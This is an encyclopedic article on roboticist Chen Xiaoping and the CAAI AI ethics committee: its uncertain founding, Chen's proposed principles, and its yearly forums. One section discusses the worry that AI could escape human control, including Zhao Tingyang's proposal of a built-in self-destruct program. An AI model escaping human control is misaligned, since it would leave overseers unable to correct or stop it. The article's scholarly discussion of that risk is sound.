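# Chen Xiaoping and the AI Ethics Committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence

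## Who is Chen Xiaoping, and how was the committee founded?

Chen Xiaoping (陈小平) is a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), a national learned society of AI researchers, appointed him to set up a committee on AI ethics and draft ethics guidelines for AI development in China. CAAI has no regulatory power, so the committee could study issues, draft guidelines and try to persuade, but ministries set the binding rules for Chinese AI companies.

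There is little public information about the committee. Most details about its founding come from press interviews Chen gave in 2019, and the sources disagree about its founding date and even its name.

### A builder of household robots

According to the entry *陳小平* in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia and a weaker source than the rest, Chen was born in Beijing in October 1955 and studied at Anhui University and USTC. His research ranges from planning methods for teams of software agents to soft robot arms driven by air pressure, but he became known for his work on service robots, which help people in homes and care settings.

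Much of that reputation came from competitions. The University of Science and Technology of China's profile *陈小平* credits Chen's teams with twelve world titles at RoboCup, an international contest in which robots play football and do household tasks. It also lists a first place in a contest for robots that assist older people. Chen was a chair of RoboCup's world event in 2008 and 2015, and later headed RoboCup's Chinese committee.

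Chen drew attention outside robotics with two robots. KeJia (可佳) is a service robot for the home, and Jia Jia (佳佳) is a realistic female humanoid that newspapers nicknamed the "Robot Goddess". He developed both from the same two ideas. The first is "open knowledge", which a robot acquires from outside sources as it works, in addition to what its programmers gave it. The second is a principle he calls 融差性, roughly "tolerance", which concerns how a machine can cope with a world that its internal model matches only loosely.

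Jia Jia also raised a question for Chen that engineering could not answer. In *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a survey of Chinese work on AI ethics from July 2017 to January 2021, Hou Naizhen (2022) recounts what Chen told a science newspaper in 2020 about experiments with the robot. Participants clearly sensed that it was neither a person nor a thing, and Chen concluded that a third kind of entity might be emerging. In a philosophy journal later that year, he added that ordinary users mostly do not care whether the feelings a robot displays are real. He thought specialists could not endorse that attitude, but he left open whether society should accept the people who hold it or try to correct them.

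By then Chen had been discussing such matters with philosophers for some time. On 27 December 2017 he gave the keynote lecture at a Peking University conference called "Humanistic Machines, Silicon-based Humans". The university's Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences hosted it with the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles research institute. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, Chen spoke on the scientific and humanistic challenges of AI, and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences replied. Zhao asked whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. He accepted that AI might one day provide for people's material welfare, but thought that doing so could harm their relationships with each other. He considered its use in weapons the gravest danger. The Berggruen Institute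 said such exchanges between scientists and philosophers were rare in China.

Chen spoke again, mainly about technique, at a workshop that the China Center held on 17 and 18 March 2018. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*, he argued that the recent advances in AI owed little to new inventions, citing the Go-playing program AlphaGo. He said researchers had traditionally built an exact analytic model of a problem and then approximated its solution mathematically. The advances came when they gave up that approach and simplified existing techniques, combined them on a large engineering scale and experimented. The talk's title, "From Analyticity to Tolerance", appears to refer to the 融差性 principle that Chen applied in his robots.

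Another speaker in Chen's session, Luo Dingsheng of Peking University, spoke about the ethics of nursing robots for older people. His concerns were privacy in the home, older people's psychological needs, how easily they could learn to use the machines, and respect for their wishes. Ten months later, Chen singled out care of older people as an especially urgent subject for his new committee. No account links this to Luo's talk, and Chen probably didn't need it to interest him in the subject, since his team had already won a contest for elder-assistance robots.

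### What kind of body CAAI is

When the committee made the news in January 2019, *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019), from the state news agency Xinhua, described CAAI as "China's only state-level AI association". Other outlets repeated the phrase, but *Leading AI Scientist Appointed To Form China's Ethics Board* (2019), from the trade publication AI Business, changed its meaning by calling CAAI "China's state body for AI", which would make Chen's committee close to a government body.

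The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) describes itself as the only "national-level academic association" in its field authorised by the Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers social organisations in China. "State-level" is best read as a rendering of that rank, meaning that CAAI is a nationwide society rather than a provincial or local one.

CAAI dates from 1981 and is affiliated with the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. It belongs to the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella organisation for the country's scientific societies, so it is not independent of the state in the way that a Western professional association might be. It does have the privileges of a learned society, including the right to recommend candidates for the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which confer China's highest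 scientific rank. It also honours practitioners. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *SJTU Professor Yang Xiaokang Elected Member of the Chinese Association* (2022) describes a long procedure of nomination, review and voting, through which CAAI elected 13 people that year. Most of CAAI's academic activity runs through its branches. CAAI says it has 49, made up of 41 "professional committees" and 8 "working committees", and Chen's committee was to be another branch.

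Such a committee can hold conferences, commission studies, publish guidelines and send proposals to the government. It can also lend its society's name to public statements, as CAAI did when it joined 15 other organisations in drafting an appeal on the global governance of AI, which NetEase's *《全球人工智能治理科技社团倡议》正式发布* reproduces. But such a committee cannot compel anyone. It issues no licences and imposes no fines, and a company that ignores its guidelines breaks no law. The OECD's *Chinese Association for AI* (2025), an entry in its catalogue of AI policy initiatives, classes CAAI as "non-binding".

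Chinese regulation also uses the term "ethics committee" for a different kind of body from Chen's. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains draft rules under which companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems must set up ethics review committees or pay an outside body to do the reviewing. These committees examine particular projects. The state issued a final trial version of the rules in April 2026. When Chen described his committee's remit in 2019, he said it was to draft guidelines for a whole field and did not mention approving or rejecting anyone's work.

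### From appointment to launch

CAAI appointed Chen in 2018, the year after the State Council's national AI plan called for ethical norms, but the month is not on record. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*, the committee also held its first conference in 2018 and was due to meet again in May 2019. The newspaper gave no place, programme or list of participants for the first conference, so it is unclear whether this was a formal meeting of members or a gathering of people Chen hoped to recruit.

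The public announcement came on 10 January 2019, in the Xinhua interview. Chen said that AI differs from other technologies because many of its applications could act autonomously. He gave the example of a humanoid robot that might one day be part of people's daily lives, with risks that nobody could yet specify. The committee would first study particular sectors, then release the research to the public, and then submit draft guidelines to policy-makers. That order fits a body without powers of its own, since its guidelines could become binding only if the government adopted them. Chen set no deadline and warned that the drafting would take "quite a while".

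Xinhua named five sectors for the first studies: data services, AI in medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing, and robots for the care of older people. The South China Morning Post gave nearly the same list, but with data privacy instead of data services and without manufacturing. Chen gave a reason for this focus on applications when he compared AI with gene editing. Two months earlier, the scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and public interest in the ethics of biomedicine had surged. In AI, Chen said, the risks lie mostly "in the applications, not in the technology itself", so people could take precautions or avoid a dangerous use.

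Chen wanted the work to draw on several disciplines. The committee's discussions included people from AI research and industry, along with specialists in sociology and law. None of the 2019 press reports names any member other than Chen, and without a membership list it is impossible to judge how much influence the sociologists and lawyers had compared with the engineers.

Chen told the South China Morning Post that AI ethics did not yet receive much emphasis in China, and that he hoped more discussion would rouse academia and industry. The newspaper presented the committee as an attempt to catch up, noting that a European Union expert group had released a first draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018. Chen thought ethics research would have little point if applications were far off, but that it had value for technologies that might come into large-scale use within 10 or 20 years.

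The May meeting took place in Nanjing, at the Global AI Technology Conference. Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019), published on 12 June, reported that Li Deyi, the head of CAAI, had "great expectations" for the committee and looked for contributions from experts abroad. By then Chen had broadened his description of the task to developing an entire system of AI ethics, including mechanisms for putting guidelines into effect as well as the guidelines themselves, and he had sketched a three-level scheme for them. He also said that AI research leaders at several organisations supported the plan, including Microsoft, the China Robot Industry Alliance, the news app Jinri Toutiao and the Berggruen centre at Peking University. Chen was the only source for that support, and the report did not specify whether it involved money or staff.

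### Three possible founding dates

Xinhua's January report is unclear about when the committee was founded. Its first sentence says CAAI had already set up a committee, but the second says CAAI had appointed Chen to set one up. Readers could therefore date the founding to either 2018 or some later time.

Hou gives the date as 26 May 2019, citing a web page of the Berggruen Institute's China Center about a forum on AI ethics in global perspective. The page is a reasonably good source because the centre had worked with Chen since 2017 and he counted it among his supporters. The date also falls in the month of the Nanjing conference, so CAAI most likely presented the committee to the public there.

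The committee apparently still had provisional status in December 2019, more than six months after the launch in Nanjing. On 11 December, 金融电子化, a magazine that covers technology in finance, published an article on Chen's ideas. Its title introduced him as head of CAAI's AI ethics committee "（筹）". The character 筹 means "in preparation", and Chinese organisations attach it to the name of a body that is already at work but not yet formally established. Hou lists the article with its full title but does not comment on the character, and calls Chen simply the committee's head.

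The three dates are compatible if they refer to different steps. CAAI gave Chen the assignment in 2018, and a preparatory group started to meet that year. The public launch followed in May 2019. Formal establishment came after December 2019 if the magazine gave Chen's title correctly, but an editor may have copied an old description of him. No source gives a date on which CAAI formally approved the committee, so the last step is an inference from one character in a headline.

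### Names and leadership since 2019

The committee's name was no more stable than its status.

| Date of source | Source | Name of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Xinhua | CAAI ethics committee |
| June 2019 | Xinhua | Professional Committee for AI Ethics |
| December 2019 | 金融电子化 | 人工智能伦理专委会（筹）, professional committee for AI ethics (in preparation) |
| June 2022 | Hou | AI ethics committee; in the abstract, AI ethics and morality committee |
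| January 2023 or later | Baidu Baike | 人工智能倫理道德專委會, professional committee for AI ethics and morality |

Some of this variation is trivial. Chinese has two common words for the subject, 伦理 (ethics) and 道德 (morality), and writers often join them, so "ethics and morality" need not indicate a reorganisation. The committee later became known by a longer name, "AI ethics and governance" (人工智能伦理与治理). This change is more substantial, since "governance" covers rules and institutions as well as principles. None of the sources in the table uses the longer name. The December 2019 title makes an earlier change unlikely, but when CAAI made the change remains unsettled, because the later entries may be based on older material.

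It is equally uncertain whether Chen still leads the committee. Baidu Baike lists him as its current head in an entry revised in January 2023 or later, but such entries often keep a post long after its holder has left. He was most recently reported in public in July 2026, when he was 70. Zhao Jiahong, Liu Yuan and Kong Renyuan (2026), in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”*, covered a forum in Beijing on "AI ethics and governance", part of the annual meeting of the China Association for Science and Technology. They quoted Chen at some length but identified him only as director of USTC's robotics laboratory. The committee post was the obvious credential to mention at such an event, so its omission counts slightly against his still holding it. But news agencies routinely give a speaker only one title, and no successor has been announced.

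## What principles did Chen propose for AI ethics?

Chen set out his principles between 2019 and 2021, in press interviews, a magazine article, two academic papers and a conference talk. He proposed them in his own name, and CAAI does not appear to have adopted them as official guidelines. In 2019 he was mainly concerned with what AI ethics was for, what kinds of rules it needed and who should write them. By 2021 he had come to believe that the way companies innovate causes more serious ethical problems than AI technology does.

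### The basic mission

Chen started from what he called the basic mission of AI ethics. According to Hou's summary of his December 2019 article, this mission is to give AI ethical support so that it increases human well-being and exists in harmony with it. AI ethics should therefore encourage AI to do good as well as prevent it from doing harm.

The duty to do good makes Chen's mission more demanding than a list of prohibitions. Under it, there is also a failure if nobody builds a machine that people badly need, even though no prohibition has been broken. He told Xinhua in June 2019 that AI ethics should help to solve major social problems, such as an ageing population, the uneven distribution of resources and unbalanced economic development. According to the summary in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, he asked in a talk in Hangzhou two years later whether AI can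 bring about the changes that humanity needs.

The December 2018 draft guidelines from the European Union's experts required the development, deployment and use of AI to respect "fundamental rights", according to the South China Morning Post. Chen's mission refers to welfare but does not mention rights. Unlike rights, a general aim of increasing welfare does not limit trade-offs that benefit many people at the expense of a few, so any such limits would have to come from the rules beneath the mission.

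### From the mission to binding codes

Chen described those rules to Xinhua as part of a three-level scheme. The top level is the basic mission, which stays the same for a long time. The middle level consists of ethical rules that follow from the mission. The bottom level consists of compulsory codes of practice for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation. The codes could then change along with the products without reopening the argument about what AI ethics is for.

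To illustrate the scheme, suppose a company wants to sell a robot that helps older people live at home. It fetches things, reminds its owner to take medicine and calls for help after a fall. The example is invented, although Chen did consider elder care especially urgent.

At the top level, the mission favours building the robot, since its owner could stay at home for years longer. It also requires the company to guard against harms, such as the robot injuring its owner or relatives visiting less because they know the robot is there.

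The middle level would contain general rules for all care robots. The concerns Luo Dingsheng raised at the 2018 workshop, including privacy in the home and respect for older people's wishes, would fit here. One rule might forbid a robot to record its owner without consent. An engineer could not build a robot from that rule alone, because it doesn't define recording or explain how a person with dementia can consent.

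A bottom-level code would settle such details. It might require the robot to delete camera images within a minute unless it has detected a fall, and it might limit the force of the robot's arm. An inspector could test a robot against these requirements, and a regulator could keep it off the market if it failed.

The example also shows a gap in the scheme. A camera in the bathroom could help detect falls, but the bathroom is also where people most want privacy. The mission supports both safety and privacy without ranking them, and Chen did not give Xinhua a procedure for resolving such conflicts or say who would write the compulsory codes.

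Robots that display affection pose a harder problem, because Chen had left open how society should respond to people who do not care whether a robot's feelings are real. Without an answer at the middle level, anyone drafting a code would have no principle to apply.

### A loop of research, application and need

Someone has to write such rules and keep them up to date. Chen's plan for this was the "panoramic dynamic view" of AI ethics (人工智能伦理全景动态观), which Hou describes as a guiding principle for setting up research institutions in the field. It works as a loop:

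1. Ethics researchers use the basic mission to draw up principles and detailed rules.
2. Technical researchers develop technology that complies with them.
3. Companies turn the results into commercial products.
4. The products give rise to new social needs.
5. Those needs become new tasks for research, and the loop starts again.

In 2019 Chen wanted separate research departments, one to develop technology that met the ethical rules and another to write and improve those rules.

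The care robot shows why the rules would need regular revision. Families who have a robot that fetches things may soon want one that can lift a person out of bed. Such a robot could drop someone, so the ethics department would have to write a new rule while the engineers were still working on the arm. Ethical work would thus begin before the product existed and continue after it was sold.

The third step is the weak point because research reaches society only when a company can make a business of it, so a need that nobody can pay to meet may never get through the loop. Chen changed his emphasis in a paper on the goals, tasks and paths of AI ethics, published in 哲学研究 (Philosophical Research) in September 2020. Hou notes that Chen no longer mentioned separate departments when discussing the system. Instead, he stressed moving from innovation judged only by its economic returns to innovation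 that is also judged by its social benefits and has room for different cultural traditions. He developed this idea further in 2021.

### Three worries about AI

The December 2019 article also sorted concerns about AI into three groups: that AI could escape human control, that people could misuse immature technology, and that widespread use of AI could harm society.

**Loss of control.** Chen dismissed the possibility that AI would rule over humans in the short term, because AI experts had not predicted it and there was no firm evidence for it. He thought that people had to face the risk in the long term, and that objective scientific research would be more useful than speculation.

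His claim about the experts was too strong. Two months earlier, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had published *Human Compatible*, a book about the danger of losing control of advanced AI. Some Chinese philosophers were also more worried than Chen. Hou reports that in 2018 Zhao Tingyang, who had replied to Chen's lecture at Peking University, called a future AI that could reflect on its entire system a fatal danger and proposed building a self-destruct program into AI. Chen's call for research was reasonable, but Hou's summary does not specify what Chen wanted researchers to study or what findings would have alarmed him. The lack of firm evidence is also limited comfort if people could not reverse a loss of control.

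Chen (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the journal 科学与社会 (Science and Society), gave a technical reason to doubt that existing AI was very autonomous. He argued that it works only in "closed" settings, roughly those where designers can specify in advance everything that matters to the task. One system he discusses is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which has at most 362 options on each turn (the 361 points on the board and a pass). Chen inferred that the impressive abilities of such systems do not come entirely from their own learning, presumably because people have done part of the work by closing the setting. Language models have since learned to handle a wide range of open-ended tasks, so his argument is now a weaker reason to think AI's autonomy is limited.

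It is unclear whether Chen has changed his mind about loss of control. His 2019 judgement predates today's large models, and his newest works on the University of Science and Technology of China's AI ethics reading list are from 2021. He spoke at the Beijing forum in July 2026, and the headline of the news report on it mentioned both growing safety risks and getting AI to do good. Those themes fit both halves of his basic mission, but they do not show what he now thinks about AI ruling over humans.

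The worry about misuse of immature technology covered harm to users, such as privacy breaches, unsafe products and unfair treatment. Chen accepted that such harm was already occurring and blamed a lack of rules and a poor understanding of AI ethics among scientists, companies and regulators. But he opposed slowing the industry down. He argued that new industries have always had problems at first and that only further development of the technology and the industry can remove them, so a delay would postpone the solutions.

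This argument works best for technical faults. Better sensors may well stop a care robot from bumping into its owner, but they will not stop a company from selling recordings of that person's home. In 2021, Chen himself traced problems such as those with user privacy to codes of practice that lag behind the technology, traditional design methods that leave ethical matters open, and a limited ability to predict long-term effects. More advanced technology would not by itself bring those codes up to date.

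Chen's main example of social harm from the widespread use of AI was that many people could lose their jobs and be unable to find new ones quickly. But he argued that many companies already struggled to fill simple, mechanical jobs because such work goes against human nature. He attributed both the labour shortages and unemployment to shifts in industry and rising productivity, and considered the use of AI unavoidable.

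The shortage of factory workers answers only part of the worry, because it does not help office workers who lose their jobs to AI and lack the skills or the wish to work in a factory. Six months earlier, Chen had himself asked how to balance gains in efficiency against the social costs of unemployment, and calling AI unavoidable does not settle how to share those costs. Zhao was also concerned that even if AI produced enough wealth for everyone, people without work could lose their sense of meaning. Chen's remark about mechanical jobs does not address this concern, because AI may also replace work that people find meaningful.

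### Is AI research value-neutral?

In his 2021 talk, Chen added the principle that regulators should treat AI research and its applications differently. He argued that AI research and its direct results are usually value-neutral, while applications are not. He classed the study of deep learning algorithms as research because ordinary users cannot do anything with an algorithm alone. Developing a neural network trained on data from a particular field counts as application, because the network is a product that can serve users. The Berggruen Institute's summary does not specify rules for either, though lighter rules for research would fit his argument.

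Chen expressed an early form of this idea in January 2019, when he compared AI with gene editing and said that most of AI's risks come from its applications. He Jiankui's experiment itself produced children with altered genes, so regulators could not intervene at a later stage. By contrast, a new learning algorithm usually affects nobody until someone builds something with it.

Chen also said that value neutrality should be the basic ethical principle of AI research. This claim is about how researchers should behave, whereas the first describes what research is like. The principle could be sound even if the description were wrong, just as judges should be impartial even though they have opinions. But the case for separate regulation depends on the description, because if research already favours some values over others, regulators have less reason to wait until it is applied.

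Three philosophers of science at Chen's university had already challenged the idea that AI is neutral. In *The Value Non-neutrality of Artificial Intelligence*, Piao Yi, Ye Bin and Xu Fei (2020) argued that the data are social in origin, algorithms have value preferences, and automated decisions reinforce existing bias. The journal accepted their paper in April 2020, more than a year before Chen's talk.

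Chen could accept two of these reasons. Social data usually enter a system when engineers train it for a particular use, which he counts as application. Automated decisions can reinforce bias only once somebody is using the system. Suppose a hospital trains a program on its past decisions about which patients receive home care. If the hospital used to neglect people who lived alone, the program may learn to assign them less care too, and its decisions will then become part of the hospital's records. This can happen even if the underlying learning algorithm favours no one.

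The claim that algorithms have value preferences challenges Chen's view more directly, because he treats the study of algorithms as research. An algorithm that minimises the average error can perform well overall while serving a small group badly. A researcher who chooses that goal has accepted a trade-off before any product exists. Yao Xin, a computer scientist who spoke at the same forum as Chen, pointed out that accuracy can conflict with fairness and that measures of fairness can conflict with each other. Chen might reply that users of a general algorithm can choose another goal, and he said only that research is "usually" neutral. But a default that thousands of engineers adopt can have large effects even if each of them could have changed it.

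Large language models make the boundary between research and application harder to draw. They absorb social values from vast amounts of human writing during training, before anyone has settled on a particular use. This stage looks like research by one of Chen's tests, because there is no specific application yet, but like application by another, because the resulting model can serve users directly.

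Chen's panoramic dynamic view raises another difficulty because it describes a loop in which social needs determine what researchers work on. If richer people's needs count for more, the choice of research topics favours them, even if every resulting algorithm is neutral.

Later Chinese philosophers have taken different sides. Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Social Justice from the Perspective of Value Philosophy*, denies that algorithms are value-neutral. Xu Meng, in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, is closer to Chen. Xu argues that dependence on data, algorithmic bias and the opacity of algorithms are inherent technical defects, which people should discuss as technical problems before judging them morally. This may be a good reason not to blame engineers for every biased result, but it does not justify leaving the defects unregulated, since technical faults can still harm people.

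Chen's distinction is useful for deciding when to regulate, because many harms depend on how people apply a technology. It does not establish that research is free of values. The university's reading list recommends the paper by Piao, Ye and Xu alongside Chen's, so his students could read both sides.

### Why Chen blames commercial innovation

If most ethical problems arise in applications, it matters who decides which applications to build. Chen said that the changes AI brings depend on the whole system of innovation around it. He called the present system Schumpeterian, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described innovation as entrepreneurs combining resources in new ways. Chen defined this kind of innovation as a commercial combination of market factors. He considered it efficient because it makes profits, generates tax revenue and meets users' needs, but said that it has no ethical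 constraints beyond these.

Chen saw two kinds of failure in this system. It neglects social needs that are not profitable enough, such as care for an ageing population and long-term employment. It can also cause harm, including digital divides, rigid social classes and a "low desire society", whose members have largely given up on consumption and advancement. He concluded that Schumpeterian innovation causes more numerous and more severe ethical problems than the technology does.

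He distinguished these from simpler problems such as unfair algorithms and insecure data, which ethical constraints on companies can solve. For example, a regulator can forbid the maker of a care robot from selling its users' data, but that rule gives the company no reason to serve a poor village where few people can afford a robot. Chen thought problems like this one come from an inherent conflict between commerce and ethics, which more constraints would not resolve.

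Chen's argument about unprofitable needs is convincing, and it follows from his basic mission, under which leaving people without help is also an ethical failure. His claim that commerce does more harm than technology is harder to assess. He listed harms but did not measure them, and many have several causes. A digital divide, for instance, may result from a combination of high prices, poor design and a lack of education. Most rich countries already pay for some elder care through taxes or public insurance, so the existing system is less commercial than his description implies.

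### Innovation for public justice

Chen's alternative was innovation for public justice (公义创新), which he also called "Gong-Yi innovation" in English. It would combine market and non-market factors in a just way. He spoke of refining and integrating what works in both the market and human nature, and did not want to abolish the market. The purpose was to make room for changes that people need but commercial innovation would not bring about.

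In his 2021 paper, Chen proposed ways to create the incentives for such innovation and offered a solution to the problems of elder care as a demonstration. He also cited a study of community-managed software projects, where volunteers and companies often develop the same program. Such projects show that commercial and non-commercial work can coexist, but they are an imperfect model for elder care because copying software costs almost nothing, while each additional older person needs more hours of care or another machine.

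A purely commercial maker of the care robot would probably start with customers who could pay. Under innovation for public justice, a local government might cover part of the cost, a charity might train volunteers to help with the robots, and the company might accept a lower return in exchange for a larger market. These details are only an illustration. In the Berggruen Institute's summary of his talk, Chen did not specify which non-market factors he meant or how much each should contribute.

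Chen also did not say in the talk who would decide what is just. *Directing innovation towards just outcomes* (2024) explains that economists and philosophers of innovation disagree about this. Many contemporary theorists want to keep Schumpeter's entrepreneurs but have the state invest in infrastructure and redistribute risks and rewards. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek object that state attempts to steer innovation face both moral problems and problems of knowledge. Chen's formula of combining market and non-market factors does not answer that objection, because it does not specify whether officials, companies or the public would choose the goals.

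Chen also did not explain in the talk what should happen when justice and profit conflict. If a company can earn more by selling companion robots to wealthy families than by supplying nursing homes, somebody has to pay it to supply the homes, compel it to, or persuade it to accept less profit. Each option needs a different institution, and a learned society such as CAAI could only persuade.

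## What did the committee do and publish?

The committee's main public activity was a yearly forum on AI ethics, which it ran with the Berggruen Research Center at Peking University. There is no evidence that it published the guidelines it promised in January 2019, even as a draft. Chen wrote about AI ethics throughout this period, but in his own name.

### The promised guidelines

None of the sector studies or draft guidelines that Chen outlined to Xinhua has appeared under the committee's name.

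Hou wrote that no concrete results from the committee could yet be confirmed, but expected it to become an important centre for AI ethics in China. Hou's survey covers July 2017 to January 2021, and Hou last checked its web sources in March 2021, more than two years after the announcement. Instead of a committee text, the survey summarises Chen's December 2019 magazine article as the position of Chen "or the committee", so readers could easily mistake his personal views for the committee's policy.

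Hou relied mainly on papers in CNKI, China's largest academic database, and on online news. That search would probably have found any public guidelines, but not a draft sent privately to a ministry. The committee may have sent such a draft, although Chen had said that the research would be made public before the draft went to policy-makers.

Other Chinese groups worked faster. Hou lists a report on technology ethics that the internet company Tencent published in July 2019, and a declaration by young computer scientists in Shanghai that August, whose eight headings included privacy and accountability. Chen's task was harder because he wanted sector studies and compulsory codes as well as general principles. That may explain a delay, but not the lack of even one sector study.

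There is no sign of the guidelines after Hou's survey either. The Berggruen Institute's long summary of the June 2021 forum does not mention a draft. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates national norms published that September by a state committee, not Chen's. The most likely explanation is that Chen's committee never finished its guidelines.

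### The first forum, in Nanjing

The committee's yearly event was the Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from a Global Perspective. The forum was part of CAAI's Global AI Technology Conference and first took place in Nanjing in May 2019.

Besides the appeal for foreign contributions by CAAI's head, Li Deyi, Xinhua reported what three foreign scholars wanted. It expressly places only Li's remarks at the conference, but the other three probably spoke there too:

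- Osamu Sakura, of the University of Tokyo and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, said that attitudes to humanoid robots and other autonomous technologies differ between East and West. He wanted comparative research within East Asia.
- Wendell Wallach, who chaired technology and ethics studies at Yale University's bioethics centre, used the self-driving car as a metaphor for technology taking control of human destiny. He wanted people to think harder about the trade-offs in AI, and hoped Chinese researchers would join an international congress on AI governance planned for April 2020.
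- Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology, wanted the United States and Europe to cooperate more with China on AI ethics research.

These were mostly requests for contact and research, and Xinhua reported no comments on the content of the guidelines. Sakura's request was relevant to that content, though. If East Asians see humanoid robots differently from Europeans, a committee that copied European rules for companion robots might forbid things that Chinese users accept or overlook things that trouble them.

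China Daily's *China hosts conference to promote AI ethical standards* (2019) reprinted Xinhua's report in edited form a week later, leaving Microsoft and Jinri Toutiao out of Chen's list of supporters. An editor may have cut the names only to shorten the list, but the change illustrates how loosely the press described that support.

Van den Hoven also gave a talk at Peking University on why responsible design should be part of AI innovation. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Ethics*, the talk was part of the institute's own seminar series, so it does not count as the committee's work.

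The second forum probably took place in Hangzhou in July 2020. Tsinghua University (2020) reported that CAAI and a district government hosted the Global AI Technology Conference there, and the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Hangzhou hosts global conference on AI* (2020) gives its dates as 25 and 26 July. The 2021 forum was the third in an annual series, so the second should have been held in 2020, but its programme and speakers are not on record.

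### Fairness, privacy and company practice in Hangzhou

The third forum took place on 6 June 2021, in Hangzhou and online, with the theme "Ethics in Digital Governance". The first of its two panels dealt with putting ethics into practice. Chen, one of five speakers, argued for innovation for public justice.

**Fairness in machine learning.** Yao Xin, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, noted that governments, universities and companies had issued 101 guideline documents on AI between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 86 mentioned transparency and 82 mentioned justice and fairness. He asked how to make systems comply, and he thought this would need technology, governance and law together.

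His example was a company that uses an algorithm to choose job applicants. Some of its data, such as years of experience, are unproblematic. Others, such as gender, are "sensitive attributes", and sorting people by them may be unfair. Yao described five kinds of fairness measure. They are based on:

1. the program's predictions alone;
2. predictions compared with actual outcomes;
3. predicted probabilities compared with actual outcomes;
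4. similarity between people;
5. causal inference, which can test whether an attribute such as gender caused a decision.

These measures can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A perfectly accurate program would choose exactly those 90 people. That is fair if fairness means that suitable men and suitable women have the same chance, but not if it means choosing the same share of each group, because the program picks 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

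To equalise those shares and still fill 90 jobs, the program would have to choose 45 men and 45 women. Even at best, it would reject 15 suitable men and accept 15 unsuitable women, reducing its accuracy from 100% to 85%. Suitable men would then have a 75% chance of a job and suitable women a 100% chance, so the program would fail the test it passed before. The example also assumes that the company knows who is suitable. If the company relied on biased managers' appraisals to judge this, even the "perfect" program would be unfair.

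Yao's solution was multi-objective learning, which trains models for several goals at once. It usually produces a range of models, some more accurate and others fairer, instead of a single best one. This makes the trade-off visible, but somebody still has to choose a model. The committee's guidelines could have included a rule about who should choose and on what grounds.

Xu Ke, a legal scholar at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, started from Karl Marx's idea that people's nature lies in what they do. He argued that algorithms control people by influencing what they do. He divided this process into three steps and matched each with protections in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which was then a bill and passed in August 2021.

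| Step | What the algorithm does | Legal protections, according to Xu Ke |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling | Gathers personal data to predict someone's job, finances, health, tastes and behaviour | Informed consent; no more detail than necessary; no obscene or discriminatory descriptions; special protection for minors, such as a complete ban on profiling them |
| Personalised recommendation | Chooses content, products and prices to suit the person, and gradually shapes their preferences | Clear labels; a way to opt out; no unjustified differences in how dominant companies treat similar customers; no personalised recommendations for minors |
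| Automated decision-making | Makes decisions without human intervention, such as fining a driver who runs a red light | Risk assessments; rights to know, to receive an explanation, to refuse and to have a human intervene |

Some of these protections depend on people having a real choice. Xu Ke's other example of an automated decision was the health code, a QR code that Chinese authorities used during the Covid-19 pandemic to show whether a person might be infected. People needed a code to enter many public places, so a right to refuse it would have helped them little compared with a right to have an official correct a mistaken code.

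Cao Jianfeng, of the Tencent Research Institute, described five trends in industry: companies were setting up internal ethics committees, building technical tools, selling ethics services through the cloud, developing standards and certificates, and training their staff. The tools included federated learning, which lets organisations train an algorithm together without sharing their data, and the "model card", a short document that explains an AI model to outsiders. Google had a team that reviewed products and deals against its AI principles, and Microsoft had seven working groups under its ethics committee.

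Cao said that existing policies do not require companies to disclose source code or training data, because disclosure could help hackers and expose users' private information without informing the public. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they do not rule out confidential inspection by a regulator. Cao's institute belongs to Tencent, so it also had an interest in the question.

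Liu Xiao, of McGill University, was more sceptical about companies. Liu mentioned Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, one of its AI ethics researchers, after a dispute over a paper on language technology. Liu also cited a magazine investigation that argued Facebook had little motive to stop its algorithms from recommending false or extremist content because such content kept users engaged. Liu argued that ethics staff are both advocates and employees. Cao lists ethics committees and tools that companies had created, but such a committee may be unable to stop a profitable product. Liu wanted users to have more control over their data, which would also weaken the largest companies' monopoly on it.

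Of the five sectors Chen had named for study in 2019, the panel discussed only data services at length. Chen mentioned elder care briefly, and no speaker focused on medicine or manufacturing. The forum therefore did not replace the missing sector studies, although Xu Ke's talk could have served as an outline for one.

### Doubts about ethics guidelines

Two speakers on the second panel questioned whether ethics guidelines, the committee's original task, were suited to the problems AI creates.

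Tobias Rees, who directed a Berggruen Institute programme on how technology changes ideas of the human, argued that AI is a conceptual problem before it is an ethical one. In his account, an ethical problem arises when something violates people's sense of right and wrong, and the remedy is to reinforce the norm. A conceptual problem arises when the ideas behind the norm stop working.

Rees argued that European scholars in the early 17th century invented the modern concept of the human by treating reason as what separates people from nature and machines. In his view, machine learning undermines this division because it shows that intelligence can occur without a brain. He concluded that norms built on the old concept may not achieve their purpose.

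This is most persuasive for questions such as how to treat a robot that seems to be neither a person nor a thing. Chen had met that question in his experiments with Jia Jia. It is less persuasive for everyday harms, because if a biased program rejects a woman for a job, her complaint is the same whether or not intelligence is unique to humans.

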